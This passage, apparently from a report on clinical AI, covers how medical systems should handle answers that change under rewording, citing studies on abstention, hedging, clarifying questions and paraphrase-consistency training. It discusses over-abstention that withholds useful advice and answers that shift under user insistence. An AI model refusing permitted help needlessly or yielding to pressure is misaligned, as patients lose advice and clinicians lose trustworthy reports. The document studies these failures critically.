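Waiting does five times as much harm on average, so the system should send the patient to emergency even though the vote was four to one against it. Given these harms, waiting is the better advice only when the chance of an emergency is below 5/105, or about 4.8%.

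It is a coincidence that one wording in five produced "emergency" and the chance of an emergency is also one in five. Suppose the model estimates a 20% risk under every wording. If it bases its advice on the most likely explanation, all five answers will be "tomorrow", but if it sends anyone with a risk above 5% to hospital, all five will be "emergency". The share of "emergency" answers therefore depends on the rule the model uses to turn risk into advice, as well as on the risk itself.

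The earlier experiment with rewordings and Mistral 7B showed that vote share approximates the model's own probability under some conditions, but that probability can be wrong too. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) sampled eight answers to each question from a medical question-answering system, mostly using the small model Qwen3-8B. On MedQA, all eight answers agreed from the start on 746 questions, and 100 of those (13.4%) were wrong. On a harder set of expert-level questions, 79.0% of unanimous answers were wrong. If vote share were the probability of being correct, no unanimous answer would be wrong. The study used repeated samples rather than paraphrases, but a model can also repeat the same mistake across different wordings.

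A hospital could get a better estimate by looking up past patients whose questions produced a four-to-one split and counting how many had an emergency. Without such records, a cautious system could give the most urgent advice that any wording produced, but each added wording would increase the chance of a false alarm. If each wording has an independent 5% chance of raising a false alarm, five wordings will raise at least one for 23% of patients who have no emergency.

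### Giving only the part that all wordings agree on

A system can give the part of an answer that stays the same across rewordings and leave out the part that changes. For example, the answers to every wording might agree that ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding for someone who takes warfarin, but disagree about how large the increase is. The system can then give the warning without the figure. Kalai and colleagues similarly recommend that a model give the most useful response in which it is at least *t* confident, which they call behavioural calibration. If the model is unsure of the exact date of someone's birthday, that response might be "sometime in autumn".

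Giving only the part that the answers share works when the disputed part doesn't affect what the user does next. In the triage example, the answers to all five wordings include the advice that a doctor should see the patient. A reply that contained only this advice would leave out the urgency, and the patient might well wait until the following week, a delay that one of the answers ruled out. A system should therefore check that the shortened answer leads to a safe action under each of the conflicting answers. The shared part can also be too general to be useful, or it can be wrong even though every wording produces it.

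### Hedging

Hedging suits cases where the answer is probably right and the user can act on the doubt, for instance by asking a pharmacist before taking a second dose. It takes little effort, but it only works if the user notices the doubt and knows what to do about it.

The hedges that models add on their own are a poor guide to which answers are wrong. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that 75.3% of wrong answers to general questions carried no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% versus 40.2%), but the degree of hedging separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.56.

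Some of the questions left out what they referred to, so the models had to guess. The models hedged their wrong answers to these questions about as often as their wrong answers to complete ones. Only 27 of 471 attempted answers (5.7%) stated an assumption or pointed out the missing context. A system that hedges when a paraphrase check shows its answer is unstable might do better, since a model that answers only once doesn't have that evidence. The wording of the hedge also matters.

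### Asking the user

A clarifying question helps when two wordings mean different things and have different answers. Someone who asks about a "collapsed lung", for example, may know whether the doctor mentioned pneumothorax or atelectasis. When there are only two readings, the system can save the user a step by answering both: "If you mean air around the lung, no. If you mean that part of the lung has lost its air, yes."

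Asking the user to clarify their question is much less useful when the wordings pass the equivalence test and the answers still differ, because the model's answer would be unstable even if the user explained perfectly what they meant. Asking which version they prefer would let them choose the diagnosis. Asking about the patient can still help, because new facts can make the model's answer less sensitive to small changes in wording.

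Whether a question is worth asking depends on whether its answer could change the advice. In the triage example, sending the patient to hospital had an average cost of 4. Suppose the system first asks whether the pain spreads to the arm, and that 90% of patients with an emergency and 30% of the others would say yes. A no lowers the chance of an emergency from 20% to 3.4%, which is below the 4.8% line, so the system can advise waiting. The average cost falls to 3.2:

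$$\underbrace{0.8 \times 0.3 \times 5}_{\text{needless visits}} + \underbrace{0.2 \times 0.1 \times 100}_{\text{missed emergencies}} = 1.2 + 2.0 = 3.2$$

The question saves 0.8, so it is worth asking if the delay does less harm than that. If only 80% of patients with an emergency would say yes, a no still leaves a 6.7% chance of an emergency. The patient should then go to hospital whatever the answer, so asking only wastes time.

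Models have been poor at asking questions. *MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) turned exam questions into conversations in which the model started with a patient's age, sex and main complaint, and could question a simulated patient who answered from the full record. Without an instruction to ask, the models never did. When told they could either ask or answer, they were 11.3% less accurate than when they answered immediately from the same initial information.

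How the system decided when to ask a question made a large difference to its accuracy. In the best versions, the model rated its confidence several times, explaining each rating, and the system asked a question only if the average was low. This improved accuracy by 22.3%, though the system still did 10.3% worse than one that had the full record from the start. The models were Llama 3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are all old now. OpenAI's HealthBench, a 2025 set of health conversations graded against criteria written by doctors, scores whether a model seeks missing context separately from how well it responds under uncertainty.

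Newer models still differ greatly in when they ask for more information. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) gave Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra 50 synthetic cases, each with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the evidence. The models could diagnose, ask for one more fact, or pass the case to a clinician. In 137 of the 200 combinations of case and evidence level, the three models did not all choose the same action. With full evidence, Gemini gave a diagnosis in 92% of cases, while Qwen asked for another fact in half of them, although none remained.

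Yang and Wu also tested whether Qwen chose useful questions. It made a correct diagnosis 43.8% of the time after receiving a fact it had asked for, compared with 38.1% after receiving a randomly chosen fact, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Qwen was also more likely to offer a diagnosis after its own question, but the diagnoses it offered were no more accurate than those it offered after a random fact. Choosing a question may therefore have made the model more willing to answer without making it better informed.

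Finally, they compared this version of Qwen with one that could only diagnose or abstain. The reported rates imply that the simpler version made 105 correct and 32 wrong diagnoses, while the version that could also ask for more evidence made 78 correct and 30 wrong. Losing 27 correct diagnoses to avoid two wrong ones is a bad trade unless a wrong diagnosis does more than 13 times as much harm as a correct one does good, even if abstaining does no harm. Some of the loss comes from the test's design, because if the model asked for more evidence on a complete case, the case ended with no diagnosis. In a real conversation, the user could say there was nothing to add.

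### Abstaining

Abstaining makes sense when the chance of being right is below the threshold and no question to the user would raise that chance. A system can abstain in two ways: either its software withholds the answer or the model itself declines to give one. Research shows that models rarely decline, and that when they do, it is often on the wrong questions.

Machcha and colleagues built the benchmark MedAbstain, published in January 2026, to separate two possible reasons a model might abstain, being offered the option and lacking information. They took 1,007 questions from MedQA and 1,000 from AMBOSS, a commercial set for doctors and students, and made four versions of each question. The first was the original, and the second added an "abstain" option. For the third, GPT-4.1-mini removed the fact that mattered most for the answer, and the fourth combined both changes. A model can't choose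 to abstain in the two versions without that option, so the comparison relies mainly on how uncertain the model was.

They measured uncertainty with conformal prediction, which returns a set of answers instead of one. It first needs questions with known answers, for which Machcha and colleagues set aside 30% of the data. In the simpler of the two methods they used, each of these questions gets a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer. The method then finds the value *q* that 90% of the scores don't exceed. For a new question *x*, it returns every option *y* whose score would also be within that limit:

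$$C(x) = \{\, y : 1 - P(y \mid x) \le q \,\}$$

Suppose *q* is 0.85, so an option needs a probability of at least 15% to be included in the set. If a model gives pneumonia 50%, heart failure 30%, a blood clot 12% and asthma 8%, the set contains pneumonia and heart failure. Over many questions, about 90% of the sets will contain the right answer, if the new questions resemble the ones used to find *q*. That 90% is an average, so the share can be much lower for a particular kind of patient. A large set means the model is uncertain.

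A set of answers can also be more stable than a single answer. If one wording gives pneumonia 45% and heart failure 40%, and another gives them 40% and 45%, the top answer changes but the set stays the same. The system can then return both diagnoses, which reflects its uncertainty and still helps a doctor choose tests. But a set that contains nearly every option is little better than abstaining.

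The table shows the average set size for some of the models on AMBOSS, without examples or step-by-step reasoning. The last two columns show how often each model abstained when it had the option.

| Model | Original | Option added | Fact removed | Both | Abstained, full question | Abstained, fact removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 3.0 | 3.6 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
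| Phi-4 | 3.3 | 4.2 | 3.9 | 5.1 | 1% | 4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 3.7 | 4.8 | 4.4 | 5.4 | 8% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 3.7 | 5.1 | 4.5 | 5.8 | 14% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.8 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.6 | 37% | 45% |

Across both sets of questions, Machcha and colleagues conclude that adding the option to abstain changed the models' behaviour more than removing a key fact did. The four open models in the table fit this pattern, but GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o became more uncertain when a fact was missing. Part of the effect is arithmetic, because the answer set can include the extra option. When GPT-4.1-nano reasoned step by step, its average set grew by exactly one, from 5.71 to 6.71.

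The abstention rates are stronger evidence of a problem. Removing the most important fact lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 76% to 60%, but the model never abstained on AMBOSS, with or without that fact. Qwen2.5 7B abstained often, but nearly as often on complete questions as on incomplete ones. When allowed to abstain, it gave about 26 fewer wrong answers and 11 fewer right answers per hundred complete questions. It was still right on only 54% of the complete questions it answered, far below either threshold in the earlier example.

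The instructions may have discouraged abstention, because they said that one option was correct and told the models to "make your best effort" to select it. But human reviewers looked at 49 of the incomplete questions and judged that an expert would decline to answer 38 of them. The Qwen model they checked had declined only five of those 38, along with two of the other 11. Larger models and step-by-step reasoning brought little improvement.

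Other tests have mostly produced similar results. *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) removed the correct answer from medical questions and added an "I abstain" option, presented as a safety decision. Leading models seldom chose it, even when they could not see the question.

The most extensive general test is *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025). It evaluates 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer, for reasons such as missing details or false assumptions. One example asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg/kg, without stating the dog's weight. Kirichenko and colleagues count any reply that avoids a definite answer as abstention, including one that asks for the missing detail. Even by this generous definition, recall (the share of unanswerable questions on which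 a model abstained) was close to zero on the medical questions, which came from MediQ.

Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less, on average, than the versions without it. They sometimes expressed doubt while reasoning but still gave a definite final answer. Models abstained more often when given a carefully written system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). The models tested, which include GPT-4o and o1, are now old. The small model that judged the replies matched human labels 88% of the time.

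Models abstain much more on some tasks. *ClinTraceBench* (2026) gave four models 1,500 questions about facts that patients' records did not contain. The models abstained between 70% and 91% of the time when given the full record, and more often when they saw only the last visit. When rephrasing a question changes the answer, however, the model needs to notice that the evidence for a diagnosis is too weak, which is probably harder than noticing that a record doesn't mention a blood type.

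A model's decision to abstain can depend on wording. *CLEAR* (2026) gave GPT-5.2 diagnostic cases in which the correct answer was missing from the list. The model abstained in over 50% of cases with one label for the abstain option, but in only 25% when the label was "I don't know". A developer who relies on the model to abstain should therefore test several wordings of the instruction to abstain. Software that withholds answers that score below a threshold avoids this weakness, though the scores may still change with the wording of the question.

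### Passing the case to a clinician

Abstaining helps most when someone better informed takes over in time. If a hospital system that reads X-rays changes its answer when the question is reworded, it can pass the case to a radiologist, who can look at the image again and check the patient's history. Handing over a case causes delay and takes up a clinician's time, and every case that didn't need a second look adds to both.

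Some systems "escalate" cases to another model rather than to a person. Srivastava and colleagues built a diagnostic system that sends a case to a "Medical Safety Supervisor", another language model, when five sampled diagnoses disagree too much. The supervisor can send the diagnosis back for revision up to three times. The full system found the right diagnosis in 49.3% of 150 simulated cases, 11.3 percentage points more than a basic version. But a case counted as correct if any of the pooled diagnoses matched, and the full system had five sets of guesses while the basic version had one, so the gain is weak evidence that the review helped.

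A clinician who takes over can also be misled by what the system passes on. Wang and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which wrong suggestions from a language model lowered doctors' diagnostic accuracy by 14 percentage points, even though the doctors had already been trained to use AI. When rephrasing flips the answer, it may be safer for the clinician to form an opinion before seeing either version.

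Not every clinician will do better than the model. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, asked 101 generalist doctors in the US to write plans for real cases that other generalists had sent to specialists. Access to GPT-5.4 improved the doctors' plans, but the plans still scored below those of the best models working alone, partly because the doctors left out good advice that GPT-5.4 had offered. The scoring was strict about actions that a plan implied but did not state, which may have penalised doctors who write briefly. Still, passing a difficult question to the right specialist may achieve more than passing it to whoever is on duty.

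### The case against frequent abstention

The same study provides the best evidence that withholding advice does harm. Wu and colleagues had specialists rate 4,249 possible actions across 100 cases, including how harmful it would be to omit each appropriate action. They then tested 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical literature before answering. The share of cases with potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% across these systems, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors.

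The researchers also scored an imaginary adviser that recommended nothing, and found that it risked severe harm in 37% of cases. Every model they tested did better, so a system that always abstained, with nobody to take over, would have been more dangerous than the worst of them. All the models also performed worse when the researchers changed case details that should not have affected the advice. A hospital that withheld the advice after every such change would probably have replaced some mild errors with serious omissions.

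The comparison shows that *a* in the threshold formula can be large, and that leaving it out makes a system too cautious. It doesn't show that an unstable answer is better than none, because unstable answers are usually less reliable than a model's average answer, and most abstentions in a hospital lead to another opinion rather than to nothing.

Wang and colleagues' system abstains when the reasons behind a unanimous answer don't support each other, or when the model gives up the answer after reading evidence against it. It sets the cut-off for abstaining using questions with known answers, so that the error rate among the questions it answers will very probably stay below a chosen limit. With a limit of 15%, it answered 55% of the MedQA questions with unanimous answers and got 9.0% of those wrong, compared with 13.4% for all unanimous answers.

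These rates imply that out of every 100 unanimous answers, the system withheld about 8 wrong ones and 36 right ones. About 81% of the withheld answers were right. If a wrong answer loses 9 points and abstaining loses none, the threshold for answering is 90%, and the system was right to withhold them. If abstaining loses 2 points, the threshold is 70%, and users would have been better off with the answers. Wang and colleagues report that the system could answer about nine in ten of these questions once it had more data from the same source, so it withheld some answers because it had too few cases to set the cut-off.

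In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), doctors and models graded written answers to clinical questions and could decline to judge. The doctors declined more often as the questions got harder. The two models whose grades came closest to the doctors' never declined. The study recommends declining only the judgements that are likely to be wrong, and warns against simply declining more often.

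A system can also reduce the harm of each abstention. If it can't tell whether someone's chest pain is serious, it can say so and still list the symptoms that need an ambulance, give the number of an urgent advice line, and say how soon to call. That advice is correct however the question is worded, and it helps the user much more than a bare refusal.

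## How to tell the user that the answer was unstable

A user who receives an instability report needs to know what changed, what stayed the same, which fact would settle the question, and what to do in the meantime. *U-Lens* (2026), a study of uncertainty in long AI replies, similarly divides the reader's task into finding the uncertain part, evaluating it, and responding to it.

Suppose a patient asks, "Can I take ibuprofen for my back if I'm on sertraline?" Sertraline is a common antidepressant. The system tries five wordings of the question. Three answers approve a few days of ibuprofen, and two advise against it. All five include the standard warning that combining the two drugs makes stomach bleeding more likely.

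### Four replies to one question

A poor reply to the patient might read:

> Ibuprofen is generally fine with sertraline, but it may carry some risk in certain cases. I am an AI and can make mistakes, so it would be a good idea to check with a healthcare professional.

This reply gives the majority answer without mentioning the disagreement. It doesn't name the risk or who is most likely to be harmed, and its last two sentences could follow any medical answer. A patient who once had an ulcer might well take the ibuprofen.

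A better reply would be:

> I can't say reliably whether ibuprofen is safe for you. When I tried several wordings of your question, I sometimes said a few days would be fine and sometimes said to avoid it. Every time, I warned that taking it with sertraline makes stomach bleeding more likely. The risk is higher if you are over 65, have had an ulcer or bleeding, or take aspirin, a blood thinner or steroids. I recommend asking a pharmacist before you take any, and mentioning anything on that list. Until then, paracetamol (acetaminophen) is usually a safer choice if you can normally take it. I also recommend that you keep taking your sertraline. If you vomit blood or have black stools, you need emergency help.

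The interim advice is safe whichever answer was right, because going without ibuprofen for a few hours does little harm. The reply mentions sertraline because a worried patient might stop taking that instead. It leaves out the three-to-two split because a patient could easily read it as a 60% chance that the combination is safe.

A poor reply to a clinician makes that mistake itself:

> Concurrent use may increase bleeding risk. Confidence: 60%. Use clinical judgement.

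The 60% is only the share of wordings that produced one answer, and the reply doesn't even say which answer. A better version would be:

> My answer changed when the question was reworded. Of five equivalent wordings, three produced "short course acceptable" and two produced "avoid". This split is not a probability. All five answers included an increased risk of upper gastrointestinal bleeding. The question does not include age, previous ulcer or bleed, or use of anticoagulants, antiplatelets or corticosteroids, any of which could change the advice. I would prefer paracetamol until you have checked these. If an NSAID is necessary, I suggest considering a proton pump inhibitor. I did not search an interaction database.

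NSAIDs are the class of painkillers that includes ibuprofen, and proton pump inhibitors reduce stomach acid. The patient needs to know whom to ask. The clinician needs to know what the system left unchecked, so the clinician's message shows how the answers split, which is the result of the check, and lists the missing facts in technical terms because they may be in the patient's record.

Neither of the better replies explains why the wording changed the answer. The system usually lacks that information, so a plausible explanation would be a guess.

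### What a system can honestly say about its own answers

A clinical AI should say "I tried your question in several wordings" only if it did. It has no grounds for calling an answer stable if it has answered only once or has only repeated the same prompt. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) gave four models seven wordings of general-knowledge and maths questions and sampled five answers to each wording. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and question set, correctness differed more often between answers to different wordings than between repeated answers to one wording. For Qwen3 8B on TruthfulQA, the rates were 17.2% and 6.6%. A system that has only repeated a prompt can tell the user that it asked again, but not that it tested other wordings.

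Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, defined what it means for a model to describe its uncertainty faithfully. They give each claim in a reply two scores between 0 and 1. Decisiveness, *d*, is how likely the claim sounds from its phrasing. Confidence, *c*, is the share of 20 newly sampled answers that don't contradict it. For a reply with *n* claims, faithfulness is

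$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |d_i - c_i|$$

Suppose a model answers without hedging that ibuprofen is fine, and 12 of 20 new answers are consistent with that. The reply scores 1 − |1 − 0.6| = 0.6. If the answer had been "probably fine", and readers took that to mean 70%, it would have scored 0.9.

To compare models, Yona and colleagues averaged the scores so that every level of confidence counted equally. A model that always sounds certain would score 0.5. Five GPT and Gemini models, all now old, scored between 0.52 and 0.57 by default. Asking them to hedge when uncertain raised the best score to 0.70, but the hedges were still weakly related to the models' confidence.

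*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 16 models and ten sets of questions. Average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 without special instructions, and from 0.50 to 0.62 with whichever simple instruction worked best on each set. Prompts that told models to reflect on their confidence improved faithfulness by up to 61%. But two methods designed to match confidence to accuracy made the hedging much less faithful, so a developer can't assume that a well-calibrated model will also hedge faithfully. Both studies measured confidence by repeating the same prompt, so neither tested rewording.

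In *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025) asked models to summarise all the answers they might give. To score a summary, they hid a word in a newly sampled answer and had a second model guess it, once from the summary and once from 50 real answers. A summary scored higher when the two guesses were closer. Summaries that models wrote without first sampling answers were no better overall than an ordinary single answer. Nearly all of the 16 models in the main test did better when they generated 10 or 20 answers and then summarised them. With ten answers, this took 3.7 seconds on average, compared with 1.6 for an ordinary answer.

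Models can also report disagreement where there is none. On 36% of questions, Qwen2.5 72B used reasoning to produce a summary that gave several possible answers, even though its sampled answers all agreed. An instability report written this way would worry the user needlessly.

Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, tested whether models can predict when their own answers will change. They showed models an edit to a prompt, asked whether it would change their answer, and compared the prediction with what happened. A model that changes its answer on only 5% of questions would be right 95% of the time by always predicting "no", so they measured how much better models did than that kind of guess. Current models had some skill, but even strong ones missed simple cases. A misleading sentence in a maths problem changed GPT-5.5's answer from 623 to 622 in nine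 of ten trials and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all ten, though both had predicted no change. The edits often added content, and the questions were not medical, so the results may differ for paraphrases of clinical questions.

When models predict their own behaviour, they may be relying on how AI models behave in general. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), predictions from a group of other models were usually at least as accurate as a model's own. One of the paper's tests was whether a model would drop a correct answer when a user suggested another. However, an earlier study cited in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained to predict it.

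A system can run a paraphrase check, answering the reworded question instead of guessing what it would have said. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models overwhelmingly failed to estimate what they would have decided under a different prompt. It addressed this by letting a model send that prompt to a fresh copy of itself and read the actual answer.

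The AI should also give this warning only when an answer is unstable. If a model is right 95% of the time and every reply carries a disclaimer, the answers with a disclaimer are also right 95% of the time, so the disclaimer doesn't help the user judge any particular answer. A paraphrase check can identify less reliable answers, but many of those are still right, so the warning should ask the user to check the answer without suggesting that it is probably wrong.

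### How readers respond to doubt

In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues tested hedges in AI replies to medical questions. They randomly assigned 404 people in the US to four groups, and each person answered eight yes/no questions using any resources they liked. Three groups also saw replies from an AI search engine, which were adapted from real Copilot replies and were correct for half of the questions. For two of these groups, a randomly chosen half of the replies included a hedge. The table shows the percentage of questions people answered correctly.

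| Replies shown | All questions | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| "I'm not sure, but…" on half | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| "It's not clear, but…" on half | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| No AI | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |

First-person hedges raised overall accuracy significantly, but the smaller gain from impersonal hedges could be due to chance. First-person hedges helped even though they were no more common on wrong answers than on right ones. They seem to have made people more careful in general, because even when a wrong answer carried no hedge, the first-person group did better than the group that never saw hedges (43.6% against 33.0%). Hedges based on a real check of the answer might help more. Still, when the AI was wrong, people who never saw its answers did best by a wide margin.

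Readers of the impersonal hedge were also more likely than readers of the other to blame conflicting information or a hard question (51.5% against 41.3%), and less likely to blame the AI (7.4% against 20.7%). When rewording changes an answer, the model is at fault, so "my answer changed" is more accurate than "the evidence is unclear". A few participants thought the hedges were there to avoid liability, and a stock disclaimer would probably encourage that suspicion.

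The wording of a hedge also affects how much people rely on the answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on trivia answers that opened with different phrases. They relied on 4% of answers that opened with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's", and 84% with either "It's most likely" or "I am sure it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgments per phrase, so small differences mean little. Still, a hedge that expresses enough doubt can have much the same effect as declining to answer, while people may hardly notice the doubt in "most likely".

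Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared models' internal confidence with the confidence that readers inferred from the models' explanations. The study had 301 participants and used exam and trivia questions with three older models. The models' own probabilities separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of about 0.75 to 0.78. The AUROC for readers who saw ordinary explanations was only about 0.59 to 0.60, and they generally overestimated the models' accuracy on the exam questions.

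Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at spotting errors. An instability report should therefore be short, because a long one may restore the trust it was meant to lower. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases where the hedge matched the model's confidence, readers were better at judging whether the model's answers were correct. Their own answers to the exam questions did not become more accurate, perhaps because they had no other source to consult. An instability report can give patients another source by sending them to a pharmacist.

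In a newer study, *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people, mostly in Europe, 15 chatbot replies about problems such as chest pain and fever. Participants generally thought the chatbot sounded confident however it phrased its advice, and disclaimers had mixed effects on whether they would seek a second opinion. More than a third rated inaccurate advice about a headache with visual disturbance as accurate. The replies differed in several ways at once, so the study can't separate the effects of tone and content. Participants also reported only what they would do. Kim and colleagues' randomised experiment is better evidence that a clear hedge at the start of a reply changes behaviour.

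Telling users that the answers conflict may affect them more than hedging does. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (2025), participants gave the same answer as a chatbot 85% of the time when its response was consistent and 62% when it was inconsistent. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that inconsistencies in an explanation can reduce reliance on wrong answers.

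People don't always treat disagreement between answers as a warning. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (2025) showed users several responses to the same question and found no significant effect on trust. Some users compared the responses to check them, while others welcomed the disagreement, especially on questions that asked for advice. A patient who sees "fine" and "avoid it" side by side could take them as two reasonable opinions and choose the more convenient one. The AI therefore has to tell the patient that the conflict makes the answer unreliable.

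### How clinicians respond

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, found only two studies that tested telling clinicians how certain an AI is. In one, showing the AI's certainty improved diagnosis overall, but clinicians did worse when the AI appeared highly certain. That is a reason not to label answers "stable", because a clinician could easily read the label as "correct", and agreement across wordings is often weak evidence of correctness.

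Showing uncertainty doesn't necessarily make doctors more cautious. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine doctors reviewed outlines that an AI had drawn on MRI scans. When they could also see the AI's uncertainty, their trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5, and their average review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds. These changes are improvements only if the doctors still catch the errors, which the two measures don't show.

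References can make a wrong answer more persuasive. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 46 dermatology physicians answered 16 questions each, first alone and then with an AI's answer and its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 decisions, however, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 of these cases when they thought no source supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought one did.

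The numbers are small, and because the physicians judged the support themselves, a persuasive answer may have made its sources look better. Still, if the system reports that its answer was unstable but cites sources for only one of the two conflicting answers, it could sway a clinician towards that answer. The system should look for evidence for both answers, or say that it hasn't.

The order of information may also matter. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Even very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% when the suggestion was wrong. The better reply to the clinician therefore opens with "Answer unstable" before giving either recommendation.

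### When the user rewords the question

Sometimes the user discovers the instability. Suppose the system tells a patient on sertraline that a few days of ibuprofen would be fine. The patient then asks, "Is Advil OK with Zoloft?", using brand names for the same two drugs, and the system now suggests avoiding the combination.

If the system simply gives the new answer, the patient may not notice the conflict or know which answer to follow. If it repeats the first answer to look consistent, it hides evidence that the answer was unreliable. It should mention the change and give the reason as far as it knows it:

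> This is different from what I told you earlier. Advil is ibuprofen and Zoloft is sertraline, so you have asked the same question twice. My first answer sounded more certain than it should have. If you have already taken ibuprofen, it's safest to speak to a pharmacist before taking more.

The rest of the reply would repeat the bleeding warning, the risk factors and the advice about sertraline. The new sentence, about ibuprofen already taken, is there because the patient may have acted on the first answer.

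A changed answer can also come from giving in to the user. What the user has added determines how the system should respond:

| What the user adds | Example | What the system should do |
|---|---|---|
| A new fact | "I had an ulcer last year." | Update the advice and say that the ulcer is the reason |
| A different question | "Could I take it every day for months?" | Answer it, and explain that long-term use is a separate question |
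| The same question in other words | "Is Advil OK with Zoloft?" | Compare the answers and report any conflict |
| Only doubt or insistence | "You're wrong, it's fine." | Check again, and change the answer only for a reason it can state |

Real messages often combine new wording with pressure, as in "Are you sure? I meant Advil." The system can separate the two by running a paraphrase check on both versions of the question. The check should include any new facts in both versions and leave out the earlier conversation and the user's objection. If the fresh answers differ with the wording, the system should report the instability. If they all match the first answer, the change probably came from the conversation, and the system should keep that answer and explain the medical reason for it. If they all contradict the first answer, the system should correct it.

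*Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* reworded questions only after a challenge from the user, so either the rewording or the challenge could have changed the answer. Its use of three challenges of different strength could partly separate these causes. If only the wording mattered, answers should change about equally often after all three. A fourth condition with rewording but no challenge would measure the effect of rewording within a conversation more directly.

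If a system has already detected that its answer changes with the wording, it should tell the user in its first reply, without waiting to be challenged, since many patients will ask only once. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study with trainee general practitioners in Germany, participants described models that sounded certain and revealed their limitations only when challenged.

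## Training a model to be stable and to admit instability

Developers can train a model to give the same answer however a question is worded, and to warn users when its answer may be wrong, but these goals can conflict. A system can check whether rephrasing a question changes the answer and report any change. Training the model to answer consistently removes this warning sign. Unless the training also makes the answers more accurate, users get as many wrong answers as before and have less reason to doubt them.

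### Training on paraphrased questions

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce a loss, a measure of how far the output is from what the developer wants. In March 2026, *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* combined two losses to make MedGemma 4B's yes/no answers about chest X-rays less sensitive to wording. Each training example contained an X-ray, a question, a paraphrase and the correct answer.

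The consistency loss compares the model's probabilities of yes and no under the two wordings, *p* and *p′*. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, *D*, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another, and averages the two directions:

$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[D(p \,\|\, p') + D(p' \,\|\, p)\right]$$

This is zero only when both wordings produce the same probabilities. The accuracy loss falls as the model gives the correct answer, *y*, a higher probability under each wording:

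$$L_{\text{accuracy}} = -\ln p(y) - \ln p'(y)$$

Training minimised the sum of the consistency loss and the accuracy loss. Using the consistency loss alone had failed because the model learned to answer "yes" to every question, which made its answers perfectly consistent but reduced its accuracy to chance. The accuracy loss penalises this strategy. A model that always gives "yes" a 99% probability has an accuracy loss of almost zero when the answer is yes, but 9.2 when it is no.

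Suppose one wording gives yes a probability of 57% and the other gives it 45%, and yes is correct. The consistency loss is only 0.03, while the accuracy loss is 1.36. Much of the gain in stability may therefore come from teaching the model the right answer under both wordings, which widens its margins. The main experiments don't include a model trained on the accuracy loss alone, so they can't separate the effects of the two losses.

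The training used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which left MedGemma's original weights unchanged and added new ones that made up about 0.1% of the model. Training used 500 pairs of questions about American X-rays. The table shows the results on 158 other questions about American X-rays and 250 about Spanish ones.

| Measure | American X-rays | Spanish X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that flipped | 14.6% → 4.4% | 13.6% → 7.8% |
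| Average change in the yes/no score | 1.63 → 0.33 | 1.08 → 0.35 |
| Accuracy | 84.2% → 82.3% | 66.4% → 69.4% |

The model became more stable on X-rays from a hospital it had not trained on, which suggests that it learned more than patterns specific to one dataset. Both changes in accuracy are small enough to be due to chance.

### Small and large changes to MedGemma

The new weights went into layers 15 to 19 of the model's 34, because the feature linked to question wording is in layer 17. Adapting layers 0 to 10 worked better in a separate test, reducing the average change in the yes/no score by 86%, compared with 80% for layers 15 to 19 and 63% for layers 25 to 33. All three versions eliminated every flip on 355 validation questions. But the main version still flipped on seven of the 158 test questions, so eliminating flips in validation doesn't guarantee stability.

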